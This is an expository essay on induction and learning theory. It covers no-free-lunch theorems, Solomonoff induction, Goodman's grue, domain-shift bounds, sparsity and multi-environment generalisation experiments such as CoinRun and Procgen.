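Ebtekar and colleagues think life began with a bias toward simplicity, because molecules that happen to form small computing devices compute simple functions more often than complicated ones. This may explain where our preference for simplicity comes from. But we know this only from experience, so using it to justify induction would be circular in the way Hume described.

### Replies to the theorems

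Wolpert drew a stronger conclusion from his theorems, that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate it with someone who predicts on three successive mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. Any prediction method makes no mistakes in one of them, one mistake in three, two in another three, and three in the last, so its average error rate is one half. Cross-validation tries several methods on held-out data and selects the one with the fewest errors. Wolpert inferred that it has no more justification than anti-cross-validation, which selects the one with the most.

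This average gives every history the same weight. Bharat Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that if all labellings of the unseen cases are equally likely, the world is completely random and nobody could learn anything in it. All methods therefore do equally badly there. Wolpert answered that an unequal weighting could favour any algorithm, so anyone who relies on a particular algorithm must show that the true weighting suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify the equal weighting too. They also see little reason to believe that the universe has an objective probability distribution over learning problems.

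The objection counts against the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but not against the weaker claim that for every algorithm whose only input is data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. The weaker claim requires no weighting. In the example with 19 numbers, arithmetic alone shows that 19^15 fitting functions give each answer at 0, but concluding that the guess f(0) = 0 is probably wrong requires weighting those functions equally.

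Sterkenburg and Grünwald then argue that many standard algorithms do not work from data alone. They have two inputs, the data and a model, which for a classifier is the hypothesis class that the user has chosen. The model expresses the user's assumptions, and the algorithm is justified if it does well relative to whatever model it receives. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, selects the hypothesis that makes the fewest errors on the sample. With n examples and a class H, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best hypothesis in H by at most

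√(ln |H| / 2n).

An algorithm that selects the hypothesis with the most errors on the sample comes as close to the worst hypothesis in H as one that selects the hypothesis with the fewest comes to the best. A similar result favours cross-validation over choosing the candidate with the worst validation score. So the usual methods are in a clear sense better than their opposites, as long as H is not too large for the sample.

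The justification is only as good as the model. In the example with 19 numbers, suppose that a learner uses the 361 linear functions and receives 1,000 examples, with every input equally likely. The bound is then about 0.054, so if the true function is f(x) = x, the expected error rate is at most about 5.4 per cent. If the true function is the cubic, no linear function agrees with it at more than three inputs, so even the best one is wrong at least 84 per cent of the time. The guarantee still holds, but it only means that the learner does almost as well as the best linear function. This failure is detectable because the errors appear in the sample. But if training only presents the inputs 4, 8 and 11, no errors appear, and the guarantee does not extend to the other 16 inputs.

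Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that their guarantees assume all examples come independently from one distribution, and they think this assumption can be relaxed only slightly. They also accept that the choice of model needs its own justification, which leads back to Hume's problem. They add that the defence is harder to apply to deep neural networks, where it is unclear what counts as the method and what as the model.

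Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves pessimistic results that don't rely on averaging. His learners see an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, one bit at a time, and predict each bit before it appears. A method succeeds on a sequence if all its predictions are correct from some point on. If that point is the hundredth bit, the method and the first 99 bits together determine the whole sequence. The possible finite beginnings are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so each method succeeds on only countably many sequences. The set of all infinite sequences is uncountable, so every method fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on.

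Under a more lenient standard, a method may keep making mistakes as long as their share of all predictions shrinks to zero. Each method then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these still form what topologists call a meagre set. Belot explains meagre sets with a game in which two players take turns adding bits to a sequence. If a set is meagre, one player can force the finished sequence to lie outside it, whatever the other does.

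Every method also has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always predicts the opposite bit and succeeds on none of the sequences the original gets right. But some methods are strictly better than others. Pairing a method with a second one, and switching between them after every mistake, can improve it. The mistakes stop on any sequence that either method would eventually get right, so the combination succeeds wherever either one does. The combination can be improved in the same way, so there is no best method.

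These results count against Wolpert's claim of equivalence, but they also show that rejecting his average does not make a universal method possible. They also limit the model-relative defence, because a user can always replace a model with one that succeeds in more situations but can never reach one that succeeds in all. However, a meagre set can still be probable. Belot uses a classical theorem that every probability distribution over sequences gives some meagre set a probability of 1. A method that succeeds only on a meagre set might therefore succeed almost every time in practice, if the world mostly produces sequences from that set.

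### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that a learner should consider every pattern a computer could produce and give more weight to those with shorter programs. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains the idea and its difficulties. If a program for a universal computer, which can run any program, is written by tossing a fair coin for each bit, a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). Let M(x) be the probability that the output of a program written this way begins with the string x. After observing x, the predictor gives the next bit a probability of M(x1)/M(x) of being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1.

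In effect, each program starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, and the predictor drops any program whose output conflicts with the data. This formalises Occam's razor by giving shorter programs more weight. If a 20-bit program and a 50-bit program both fit the data so far, the shorter one has 2^30 (about a billion) times as much weight.

The method's main attraction is a limit on its total error. If the predictor gave probability p to the bit that then occurred, its loss on that bit is log₂(1/p). The loss is 0 if it was certain of the right answer and 1 if it gave both answers a probability of one half. Because the probabilities of successive bits multiply, their losses add up, and the total loss on x is log₂(1/M(x)). If a program of ℓ bits generates the sequence, that program alone contributes 2^(−ℓ) to M(x), so the total loss never exceeds ℓ, however long x becomes.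 The predictor loses at least 1 each time it gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most ℓ times, or 50 times for a 50-bit program.

The guarantee does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because it assumes that a program generates the sequence. Sterkenburg regards this as a genuine assumption about the world, though a broad one. However, nobody can build the predictor. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 how to defeat any predictor that a computer can run, by constructing an endless sequence that at each step takes a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. So a predictor that learns every computable sequence cannot be computable. Solomonoff's predictor is not computable because some programs run forever without producing more output, and no general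 procedure can identify them all.

A computer can approximate M more closely the longer it runs. But anyone who uses an approximation has to stop it at some point, and Sterkenburg observes that any computable stopping rule turns it into a predictor that Putnam's construction defeats. He thinks the natural conclusion is that no universal prediction method exists.

### The constant and Goodman's riddle

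A program's length depends on the language it is written in. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists usually deal with this by proving only results that hold for every universal computer and treating the choice between computers as largely insignificant. Their reason is that a program for one computer can run on another with an interpreter in front of it. If the interpreter is c bits long, the shortest program for any string is at most c bits longer on the second computer than on the first. Because c is the same for all strings, its share of the total length becomes negligible as the data grow.

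Sterkenburg objects that this holds only if one chooses the two languages first and then lets the data grow. For data one already has, one can find two languages that differ by as much as one likes. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any probability distribution amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language, because one can always give the more probable strings the shorter codes. Averaging over languages is as arbitrary as choosing one, because, according to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a prior over all universal computers yields the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction.

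This revives Goodman's objection that "green" is simpler than "grue" only for people who start with "green". Suppose that in an ordinary programming language "dog" takes 100 bits, and "dog XOR yellow pixel", which also checks the top-left pixel, takes 120. In another language, the XOR rule is a basic expression of 100 bits, and "dog" takes 120 because it has to cancel the effect of the pixel. A learner using the ordinary language favours "dog" by 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one, and a learner using the other language favours the XOR rule by the same odds. Both rules fit every photo with a red pixel, so training on more of these photos doesn't change either learner's odds. Twenty bits are negligible beside the information in a million photos, but they determine what each learner predicts for the first photo with a yellow pixel.

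Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why Solomonoff's predictor works. The limit on total error holds because every program receives some positive weight. If the true program has weight w, the total loss is at most log₂(1/w), whether or not w depends on the program's length. One can also define the same class of predictors without a fair coin, which removes the connection between probability and program length.

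One weak argument for simplicity applies in any language. The weights of infinitely many programs cannot add up to more than 1, and only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so the weights must approach zero as programs get longer. But this does not show which of two particular rules to prefer, such as one of 100 bits and one of 120.

### Simplicity relative to what the learner knows

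Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity is relative and propose measuring it against the information a learner already has, which they call the learner's information vantage point. In their example, the more useful information a person has, the shorter the instruction they need to specify the text of *Hamlet*. Someone with no other resources needs the full text, someone with a decompression program needs only a compressed file, and someone with internet access needs only a short command to download the text.

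Formally, the universal computer gets a second input, q, which holds everything the learner can look up. Let M_q(x) be the probability that a random program with access to q produces an output beginning with x. The relativised predictor uses M_q in place of M. In the cats and dogs example, q might include the developer's knowledge that a camera does not change the species of the animal in front of it.

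Their main theorem compares this predictor with any rival whose code is p. Let I be the amount by which the predictor's total loss on the data would fall if it could look up p as well as q. This measures how much information about the data the rival's code adds to what the learner already has. The theorem is

(loss of M_q) − (loss of the rival) ≤ I + c,

where c depends only on the underlying universal computer. The proof has two steps. A Solomonoff predictor with access to p gives the rival some positive weight, so it loses at most a constant more than the rival. Giving it access to q as well can cost at most another constant. The rival's loss is therefore no smaller, up to a constant, than the loss of a predictor that can look up both p and q. By definition, this is I less than the loss of M_q.

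A rival that contains the answers to the test can thus do far better than M_q, but the information in those answers limits its advantage. A further theorem shows that if a short program generates rivals, even using random numbers, their average value of I is at most the program's length plus a constant. So nobody can produce a much better predictor without new information or great luck. These results hold for every data sequence, including one that an adversary chooses.

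Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that no realistic alternative will do much better than M_q, not that M_q will predict accurately. Like Reichenbach and Schurz, they defend a method as the best available, and it may still fail. The comparison also assumes that people and their machines can do only what a computer could do.

The proposal gives someone with an ordinary education a reason to prefer f(x) = x to the cubic. A short program can pick out f(x) = x after the first observation, but picking out the cubic takes all three observations or equivalent information. This resembles Goodman's appeal to entrenchment, except that it relies on everything the learner can look up rather than on the history of word use. It also faces the same objection. A community whose textbooks and software had always used the cubic would find the cubic more accessible, and the theorem would apply to that community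 too.

Ebtekar and colleagues reply that a learner need not commit to one language, because q can contain interpreters for all the languages available to it. But the predictor still needs an address to find each interpreter, and some addresses are shorter than others. If the addresses of the ordinary language and the pixel-checking language are equally long, "dog" and "dog XOR yellow pixel" are equally probable. Otherwise, the one whose language has the shorter address is more probable. Ebtekar and colleagues think that a suitable choice of computer keeps this extra length small. A small constant matters little over a long sequence, but it can decide an answer that the data leave open.

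Simon McGregor, Daniel Herrmann, Sven Neth and Sterkenburg have disputed the older claim that Solomonoff induction is a gold standard for inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg wrote his chapter before the new proposal appeared, but some of his objections apply to it too. Like Solomonoff induction, M_q is incomputable, so no learner could use the predictor that the theorem recommends. Ebtekar and colleagues present it as an ideal for unlimited computing power. They note that a computable approximation can compete with every fast and short rival, though the extra running time grows exponentially with the length of the rival's program. Sterkenburg's doubt about Occam's razor also applies, since the new proof still relies on every rival having some positive weight. Ebtekar and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that neural networks have a similar bias, but experiments are needed to settle whether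 they do.

### Total error and the first shifted case

A limit on total error, like the bound on the meta-inductivist's average loss, can hold even when the one prediction about a new environment is badly wrong. Suppose a Solomonoff predictor uses the language in which "dog XOR yellow pixel" is a shorter rule than "dog", but "dog" is correct. If we consider only these two rules, the predictor gives the right answer for the first yellow-pixel photo a probability of about one in a million, a loss of about 20 bits. Its total loss stays within the guaranteed limit even though it was almost certain of the wrong answer.

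A long training period can make this worse. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a sequence of n zeros followed by a 1. As n grows, the predicted probability of the 1 approaches zero, because a program that switches at the right moment has to contain n, which takes 20 bits or more for a typical number around a million. The total loss remains small compared with the sequence's length, but nearly all of it may come from the final 1.

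They also describe a way to limit such overconfidence. The learner can store its past observations in q and start predicting afresh when a new episode begins, using the past as background information instead of continuing the old sequence. The probability of a 1 then stays above some fixed positive level, however many zeros came before. But the regret bound applies to each episode separately, so the bound on total regret grows with the number of episodes. The learner also has to know when a new episode has begun.

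Even then, the guarantee for a single yes-or-no answer is weak. A predictor that always gives each answer a probability of one half has a loss of exactly 1. The theorem's upper bound on M_q's loss is about 1 plus a constant, so it does not guarantee that M_q does better than a coin toss on the first case from a new environment.

Hedging is also less useful when the learner has to act. The pet door must either open or stay shut, and its performance depends on whether that decision is right. Ebtekar and colleagues show that their theorem fails if loss is measured by counting mistakes instead of by probabilities. An adversary can construct a sequence on which the predictor's best guess is wrong every time, even though one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time. They consider such a sequence unnatural because no computer could construct it, and they suspect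 that a weaker version of the theorem might hold.

They suggest that the ideal predictor, M_q, could still help to diagnose failures. Some image classifiers tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background, so they misclassify water birds photographed on land. If M_q would avoid this mistake given the same photos and prior information, a better general-purpose algorithm might avoid it too. If M_q would make the same mistake, a better algorithm is not enough, and developers have to supply more data or an assumption about which features matter. Since nobody can run M_q, developers would have to estimate what it would do.

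## What can one training distribution guarantee about another?

Even an ideal predictor may get the first case from a new environment wrong, so developers need an assumption that links the environment to their training data. Learning theorists have proposed several and worked out what each one guarantees. They usually study a setting where the learner gets labelled examples from one training distribution and never finds out whether its answers at deployment are right. The learner may also get unlabelled deployment inputs, such as photos from a second camera without the names of the animals.

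### Overlap

The simplest assumption is that whatever happens at deployment also happened in training, though perhaps less often. Aaronson and colleagues express this with a number r between 0 and 1, called the weight ratio. If ε is again the error rate the user will tolerate, then any set of cases with a probability of at least ε at deployment must have had at least r times that probability in training.

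Suppose that photos with a yellow top-left pixel make up 50 per cent of deployment but only 5 per cent of training, and that photos of each kind otherwise look the same in both. Then r is 0.1. The rule "dog XOR yellow pixel" is wrong on half of the deployment photos, so it is also wrong on 5 per cent of the training photos. In general, a rule with an error rate of ε or more at deployment has an error rate of at least rε in training. The classical proof needs nothing else, so for a finite hypothesis class H, the bound becomes

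m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / (rε).

For a class of 2^20 hypotheses, with ε and δ at 0.01, the number of training photos rises from about 1,850 when r is 1 to about 18,500 when r is 0.1 and about 185,000 when r is 0.01. When r is 0, no number is large enough, because a rule can make no errors in training and still fail throughout deployment.

The definition ignores sets of cases with a probability below ε. If yellow-pixel photos never occur in training but make up only 0.5 per cent of deployment, then red-pixel photos must make up at least half of any set with a deployment probability of 1 per cent. So r is about 0.5, and the learner needs only twice as many examples. It may get every yellow-pixel photo wrong, but those errors fall within the 1 per cent that the user tolerates.

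If unfamiliar cases are more common, training may still help up to a point. Suppose half of the deployment photos come from the training camera and half from a camera whose photos have labels unrelated to anything in training. Training can raise a learner's accuracy from the 50 per cent it would get by guessing to about 75 per cent, but more training photos will not raise it further. In the classical setting, by contrast, if a class of concepts can be learned slightly better than chance on every distribution, it can also be learned to any desired accuracy. Geisa and colleagues prove that this equivalence between weak and strong learning fails out of distribution.

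Overlap is also stricter than necessary, because it covers every set of cases, including those that make no difference to the answer. If all deployment photos have a yellow pixel and no training photo does, r is 0 even for a learner that ignores the pixel. Aaronson and colleagues think most of the shifts people care about in practice may be like this.

### A bound that depends on the hypothesis class

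Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, count only the differences between distributions that affect the hypotheses under consideration. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of many users and then given to a new user.

For any two rules in H, call the share of cases on which they give different answers their disagreement rate. Let D be the largest amount by which this rate differs between training and deployment, for any pair of rules in H. (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues define the divergence between the distributions as twice this amount, so D is half the divergence.) Let λ be the training error plus the deployment error of the best joint hypothesis, which is the rule in H with the smallest such sum. Then every rule h in H satisfies

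deployment error of h ≤ training error of h + D + λ.

To prove this, let h\* be the best joint hypothesis. Whenever h is wrong at deployment, either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree. So the deployment error of h is at most the deployment error of h\* plus their disagreement rate at deployment. This disagreement rate is at most D higher than in training. In training, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

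Suppose the spam filter misclassifies 2 per cent of the training email, D is 5 per cent, and some filter in the class misclassifies 1 per cent of the email from each source. Then λ is 2 per cent, and the spam filter will misclassify at most 9 per cent of the new user's email.

Developers can estimate D without labelling the new user's email. They mix it with training email and look for two filters whose disagreements tend to pick out the new user's messages. If no pair does this well, D is small. The estimate needs a lot of data. For a class with a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 messages from each source, the bound must allow about 20 percentage points for sampling error, at 99 per cent confidence. Estimating λ is harder because it depends on the correct labels at deployment.

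In the red-pixel example, if H contains both "dog" and "dog XOR yellow pixel", the two rules never disagree in training and always disagree at deployment. So D is 1, and the bound permits an error rate of 100 per cent, even if the learner has chosen "dog", because D depends on the whole class and not on the chosen rule. If H contained only rules that ignore the pixel, and the photos were otherwise alike, D would be 0, but the developer would need a reason to exclude the other rules.

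### Why unlabelled data are not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that, in general, an algorithm cannot avoid these limits by using the unlabelled deployment inputs to choose its rule. Even under covariate shift, the assumption that each input has the same correct label in both distributions, neither a small D nor a small λ guarantees success on its own.

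The construction alternates training and deployment inputs along a line. Suppose a street has 1,000 houses and the learner has to predict which have flooded. Each rule in its class has the form "houses numbered below t have flooded, and the others have not". The training data cover the 500 odd-numbered houses, none of which has flooded. The deployment cases are the 500 even-numbered houses.

Two rules of this form disagree about one continuous stretch of the street. The numbers of odd and even houses in any stretch differ by at most one, so D is at most 0.002. Covariate shift also holds, because no house number occurs in both distributions, so none can have conflicting labels.

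The even-numbered houses might all have stayed dry, or they might all have flooded, perhaps because they stand on the river side. In both worlds, the learner gets the same labelled odd numbers and the same unlabelled even numbers. By Zhao's argument about two worlds, it is therefore wrong about at least half of the even-numbered houses in at least one of them. The error of the best joint hypothesis, λ, is 0 in the dry world and 1 in the flooded world, and the learner cannot tell from its data which value is correct.

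A variant of the example has a small λ and a large D. Suppose that the odd-numbered houses have flooded up to number 700, stayed dry from there to 900, and flooded from there to the end of the street. The deployment cases are the even-numbered houses above 900, which again have either all flooded or all stayed dry. If they flooded, the rule "every house has flooded" is wrong only about the 20 per cent of training houses that stayed dry. If they stayed dry, the rule "only houses below 701 have flooded" is wrong only about the 10 per cent of training houses above 900. So λ is at most 0.2 either way, and shortening the last two stretches makes it as small as one likes. But D is 0.9, and the learner still can't tell whether the deployment houses flooded.

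Many researchers respond to a shift by reweighting, which gives more influence to the training cases that most resemble the deployment inputs. On this street, a learner that minimises its training errors chooses the rule "only houses below 701 have flooded" and predicts that the deployment houses are dry. A learner that reweights gives more weight to the odd-numbered houses above 900 and predicts that the deployment houses have flooded. One learner is right about every deployment house and the other about none, but the data do not show which is right.

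Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is a weak assumption. When there are many more possible inputs than examples, the same input rarely appears in both samples, so almost any pattern of labels is compatible with the assumption. They add that giving the missing inputs a very small probability in training would make the weight ratio positive, but the learner would still need an enormous sample to benefit.

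Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions about how the distributions are related, the total number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But they also describe settings where most of these examples can be unlabelled deployment inputs, which are often much cheaper to collect than labelled ones. These unlabelled inputs can therefore help, provided a further assumption connects them to the labels.

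### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues propose assuming that the correct answer depends on only a few features of the input. They call a rule k-sparse if it uses at most k of the n available features. Suppose the true rule f is k-sparse and the learner considers only k-sparse rules. Given enough training examples, it is very likely that every such rule h that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε, both in training and at deployment, provided that the features used by f or h have the same joint distribution in both places. All other features may change in any way.

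The sample size grows roughly in proportion to (d + k log n)/ε, where d is the VC dimension of the rules available for any k features. The k log n term reflects the extra examples needed because we don't know which of the n features matter, and it is small. With yes-or-no features and k = 2, there are 16 possible rules for each pair of features. For this number of rules, with ε and δ at 0.01, the bound for finite classes gives about 2,050 examples for 1,000 features and about 3,430 for a million.

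To prove this, let A be the set of features that f or h uses. Whether the two rules disagree about a case depends only on its features in A. Since these features have the same joint distribution in training and at deployment, the rules disagree equally often in both. The error rate of h is therefore the same in both, so the classical bound on its error rate under the training distribution also applies at deployment. This holds even when the two distributions have no cases in common, as when every deployment photo has a yellow pixel and no training photo does.

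It is not always enough for the distributions to agree on the features that the true rule uses. Suppose the features are "dog" and "yellow pixel", and half the photos show dogs both in training and at deployment. The true rule uses only "dog", whose distribution has not changed, but the yellow pixel is absent from every training photo and present in every photo at deployment. If k is 2, the learner may choose "dog XOR yellow pixel", which it could not choose if k were 1. This rule fits all the training photos and is wrong about every photo at deployment. The theorem gives no guarantee for it, because the distribution of "yellow pixel" has changed.

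Sparsity does not exclude every misleading rule. Suppose that half the animals are dogs both in training and at deployment, but in training every dog wears a collar and no cat does, while at deployment it is the other way round. The rules "collar" and "dog" each use one feature and fit the training data perfectly. Each feature on its own has the same distribution in both places, but the joint distribution has changed, so the rule "collar" is always wrong at deployment. The theorem gives no guarantee for this rule, but the developer cannot tell from the training data that the condition has failed. Data from several environments in which collars and dogs do not always go together might reveal the failure.

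Aaronson and colleagues also prove weaker versions of the theorem. If the distributions overlap on the features in A with a weight ratio of at least r, without matching exactly, the required sample grows by about 1/r, as before. If no sparse rule is perfect, and the learner picks one with the fewest training errors, the deployment error is at most

(opt + λ)/r + ε,

where opt is the lowest training error that any rule in the class can achieve. If opt is 2 per cent and λ is 5 per cent, this is 7 per cent plus ε when the features match exactly, but 70 per cent plus ε when r is 0.1. The bound includes λ, so anyone who wants to use it has to assume that some sparse rule works well in both places.

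### From California to Texas

To see whether sparsity helps in practice, Aaronson and colleagues trained a model on 2024 census survey data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on data from Texas. They kept only people in the 30 most common occupations, which left 81,451 from California and 58,797 from Texas. Each person had 711 features, most of them yes-or-no answers about things like occupation and place of birth. Only 287 of these came from the questions the benchmark uses to predict income, and the rest were included as possible distractions.

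The experiment used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to make a prediction, with a penalty on the size of the weights that sets many of them to exactly zero. It varied the strength of the penalty and averaged the results over five random splits of the California data. The table shows some of the results as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for people above the income threshold and the accuracy for people below it.

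| Features used (average) | California, held-out people | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 52 | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas is highest with about 102 features. With 702, it is 9.5 percentage points lower, while accuracy on held-out Californians is almost unchanged. Testing on more Californians would therefore not have revealed this drop. Aaronson and colleagues also measured how much each feature's distribution differed between the states. The largest difference among the features in use rose sharply at around 100 features, where accuracy in Texas stopped improving.

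They describe this result as an association. They compared features one at a time, whereas the theorem concerns their joint distribution, and they do not know which features the true rule uses. A weaker penalty also allows larger weights as well as more features. At the weak end, reducing the penalty by a factor of 20 added only about one feature on average, but accuracy in Texas fell from 79.0 to 77.3 per cent, so the number of features can't account for the whole decline. Between about 50 and 450 features, accuracy in Texas stays within about 0.7 points of its best value. A developer who picked the model with the best held-out accuracy in California would have used about 449 features and reached 86.2 per cent in Texas, 0.6 points below the best result.

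### Directions instead of features

Sparsity depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose a bank approves a loan when the applicant's income exceeds their debts. The rule uses two features if the bank's records list income and debt, but only one if they list the sum and difference of the two. Neural networks often begin by mixing their inputs in this way, so a rule that is sparse in one set of coordinates may not be sparse in another.

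Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend their theorem to rules they call subspace juntas. Such a rule computes k weighted sums of the n input numbers, and its answer depends only on those sums. The bank's rule uses one sum, income minus debt, so k is 1 in either set of records. The guarantee now requires the weighted sums used by the true rule and the learned rule to have the same joint distribution in training and at deployment. Everything else about the input may change. In the loan example, applicants at a new branch might have both higher incomes and higher debts, as long as income minus debt has the same distribution as before.

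A k-sparse learner only has to find k features in a list, so its sample size grows with the logarithm of n. A learner that has to find a direction in n-dimensional space may need a larger sample, which grows in proportion to n. Aaronson and colleagues show that this faster growth is unavoidable, because even the rules that cut the space in two with a flat boundary through the origin have a VC dimension of n.

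The rule applied to the sums must also be reasonably simple. Suppose a function g rounds a number down and outputs 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even. Three points lie at distances 2, 4 and 8 from the origin along one axis, with labels 1, 0 and 1. The labels form the binary fraction 0.101, which equals 0.625. Multiplying the distances by 0.625 gives 1.25, 2.5 and 5, which round down to 1, 2 and 5, so g outputs 1, 0 and 1. Other multipliers produce every other set of labels, and the same method works for any number of points. The VC dimension is therefore infinite, even though g is fixed and k is 1. Aaronson and colleagues avoid this by allowing only rules built from a limited number of polynomial inequalities. These rules include many of the usual neural network designs.

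### Does sparsity answer Goodman?

Aaronson and colleagues apply their theorem to "grue" by giving the learner two features, the time t and a feature e that is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The learner has to predict whether a stone is green or blue, and all its examples come from before some time T. The ordinary rule, that emeralds are green and sapphires are blue, depends only on e. The grue rule gives the same answers before T and the opposite ones afterwards, so it depends on both e and t. A learner limited to one feature has to choose the ordinary rule. The theorem then guarantees that this rule will keep working after T, provided that the true rule also uses one feature and the mix of emeralds and sapphires stays the same.

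Goodman would reply by changing the vocabulary. If the learner has to predict whether a stone is grue or bleen, the same two rules use different numbers of features.

| Rule | Features needed to predict "green" or "blue" | Features needed to predict "grue" or "bleen" |
|---|---|---|
| Emeralds are green, sapphires are blue | e | e and t |
| Emeralds are grue, sapphires are bleen | e and t | e |

A learner that uses the second vocabulary and is limited to one feature will expect emeralds to be blue after T. The theorem holds in both vocabularies. It assumes the true rule is sparse, so people who start with different vocabularies will disagree about which rule is likely.

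We can also redescribe the input features. Let x be 1 for a dog and y be 1 for a yellow pixel, and let z be x XOR y. A learner that receives z and y has the same information as one that receives x and y. In terms of z and y, "dog XOR yellow pixel" depends only on z, while "dog" depends on both.

Subspace juntas do not solve this problem, because replacing x with z is not a rotation. A rotation keeps all distances the same. In the original coordinates, a cat with a red pixel is at (0, 0) and a cat with a yellow pixel is at (0, 1), so they are 1 apart. In the new coordinates, the cat with the yellow pixel is at (1, 1), so they are √2 apart.

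The extension also removes an advantage that "dog" had in the original coordinates. The rule "dog XOR yellow pixel" gives 1 exactly when x + y equals 1, so it depends on a single weighted sum and is a subspace junta with k = 1, just as "dog" is. Allowing only rules with a single cut-off, such as "answer 1 if the sum is above 0.5", would exclude the XOR rule, but it would also exclude ordinary rules such as "weighs between 150 and 185 pounds".

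Aaronson and colleagues recognise that the choice of features matters. They assume that experience always arrives through distinguished features, such as sight and hearing, and offer sparsity as a way to make Occam's razor precise under that assumption. For photos, these features are pixels, and recognising a dog may take nearly all of them. A rule that uses every pixel except the top-left one is hardly sparse, and a rule that uses the top-left pixel but ignores some other one is just as sparse. The argument for "dog" works only if the learner's inputs already include "dog" or a few features that determine it.

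A developer can still give a reason to treat x rather than z as a feature, since painting over the corner of a photo changes z but not the animal. But as with the second camera, this knowledge comes from outside the training photos.

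## What do several training environments add?

Developers can't tell from one camera's photos whether the colour of the top-left pixel matters, but they can tell once they have labelled photos from a second camera that makes that pixel yellow. They therefore often collect training data from several environments, such as cameras, hospitals or game levels. With enough environments, they can estimate how often a system would fail in another one from the same source. They can also compare the environments to find which relations stay the same when circumstances change, which may help in environments from other sources.

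### Environments as random draws

Suppose a factory makes cameras that vary slightly, and a developer tests a finished classifier on 300 of them, picked at random. The classifier passes on a camera if it makes few enough errors. If it would fail on a share q of the factory's cameras, it passes on all 300 with probability (1 − q)^300, which is 0.049 for q = 0.01. A classifier that would fail on 1 per cent or more of the cameras would therefore pass on all 300 less than 5 per cent of the time. So if the classifier does pass on all 300, the developer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that q is below about 1 per cent. After n passes and no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on q is about 3/n.

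This proof is the same as the one for a single distribution, with cameras in place of photos. The photos can now come from different distributions, as long as the cameras all come from one. So the 1 per cent limit doesn't apply to another factory's cameras, or to the same factory's cameras after the design changes.

The limit depends on the number of environments, not on how much data each one supplies. Three cameras with 100,000 photos each supply as many photos as 300 cameras with 1,000 each, but after three passes the limit is still 63 per cent. Researchers often have few environments. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) notes that five benchmark image datasets contain only four or six environments each, too few to compare methods' worst-case performance. Even six passes out of six would leave a limit of 39 per cent.

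The developer also has to finish the classifier before the test. If she instead searches 2^20 rules for one that passes on all 300 cameras, she may find a bad rule that passed by luck. Correcting for this with the bound for finite classes raises the limit to (13.86 + 3.00)/300, or about 5.6 per cent.

### Training on thousands of game levels

Computer games are an easy source of environments. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun, a game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. A program builds each level from a number, so researchers can make as many levels as they like. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy so that it earns more reward. Some trained on a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited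 supply, all for the same number of time steps. They then played new levels from the same program. The only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin, so an agent's score is proportional to the share of levels it completes.

| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
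| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, the agent was almost perfect on those levels but failed on about a third of new ones. The gap nearly disappeared with 16,000 training levels. Agents needed far more environments to close the gap in a second game, which involved navigating random mazes. After training on 1,000 mazes, they scored 92.1 on those mazes and 68.1 on new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes.

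CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark for measuring generalisation that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In almost every game, agents trained on a small set of levels did much worse on new ones, and they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. Larger networks generalised better. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also raised agents' scores on the training levels themselves. Cobbe and colleagues think this is probably because a large set contains levels of every difficulty, and the easier ones prepare the agent for the harder ones.

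In another experiment, the agents met the levels in a fixed order, and each attempt began at the first level and ended at the first failure. In most games, they became competent at the first several levels. Randomising the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. These results are from 2019, but *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still describes significant gaps between training and test performance for leading algorithms in all 16 games.

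Procgen is a favourable case because the new levels come from the same program as the training levels. In CoinRun, that program always puts the coin at the right-hand end, so testing on more levels cannot show whether an agent has learned to reach the coin or to run to the right.

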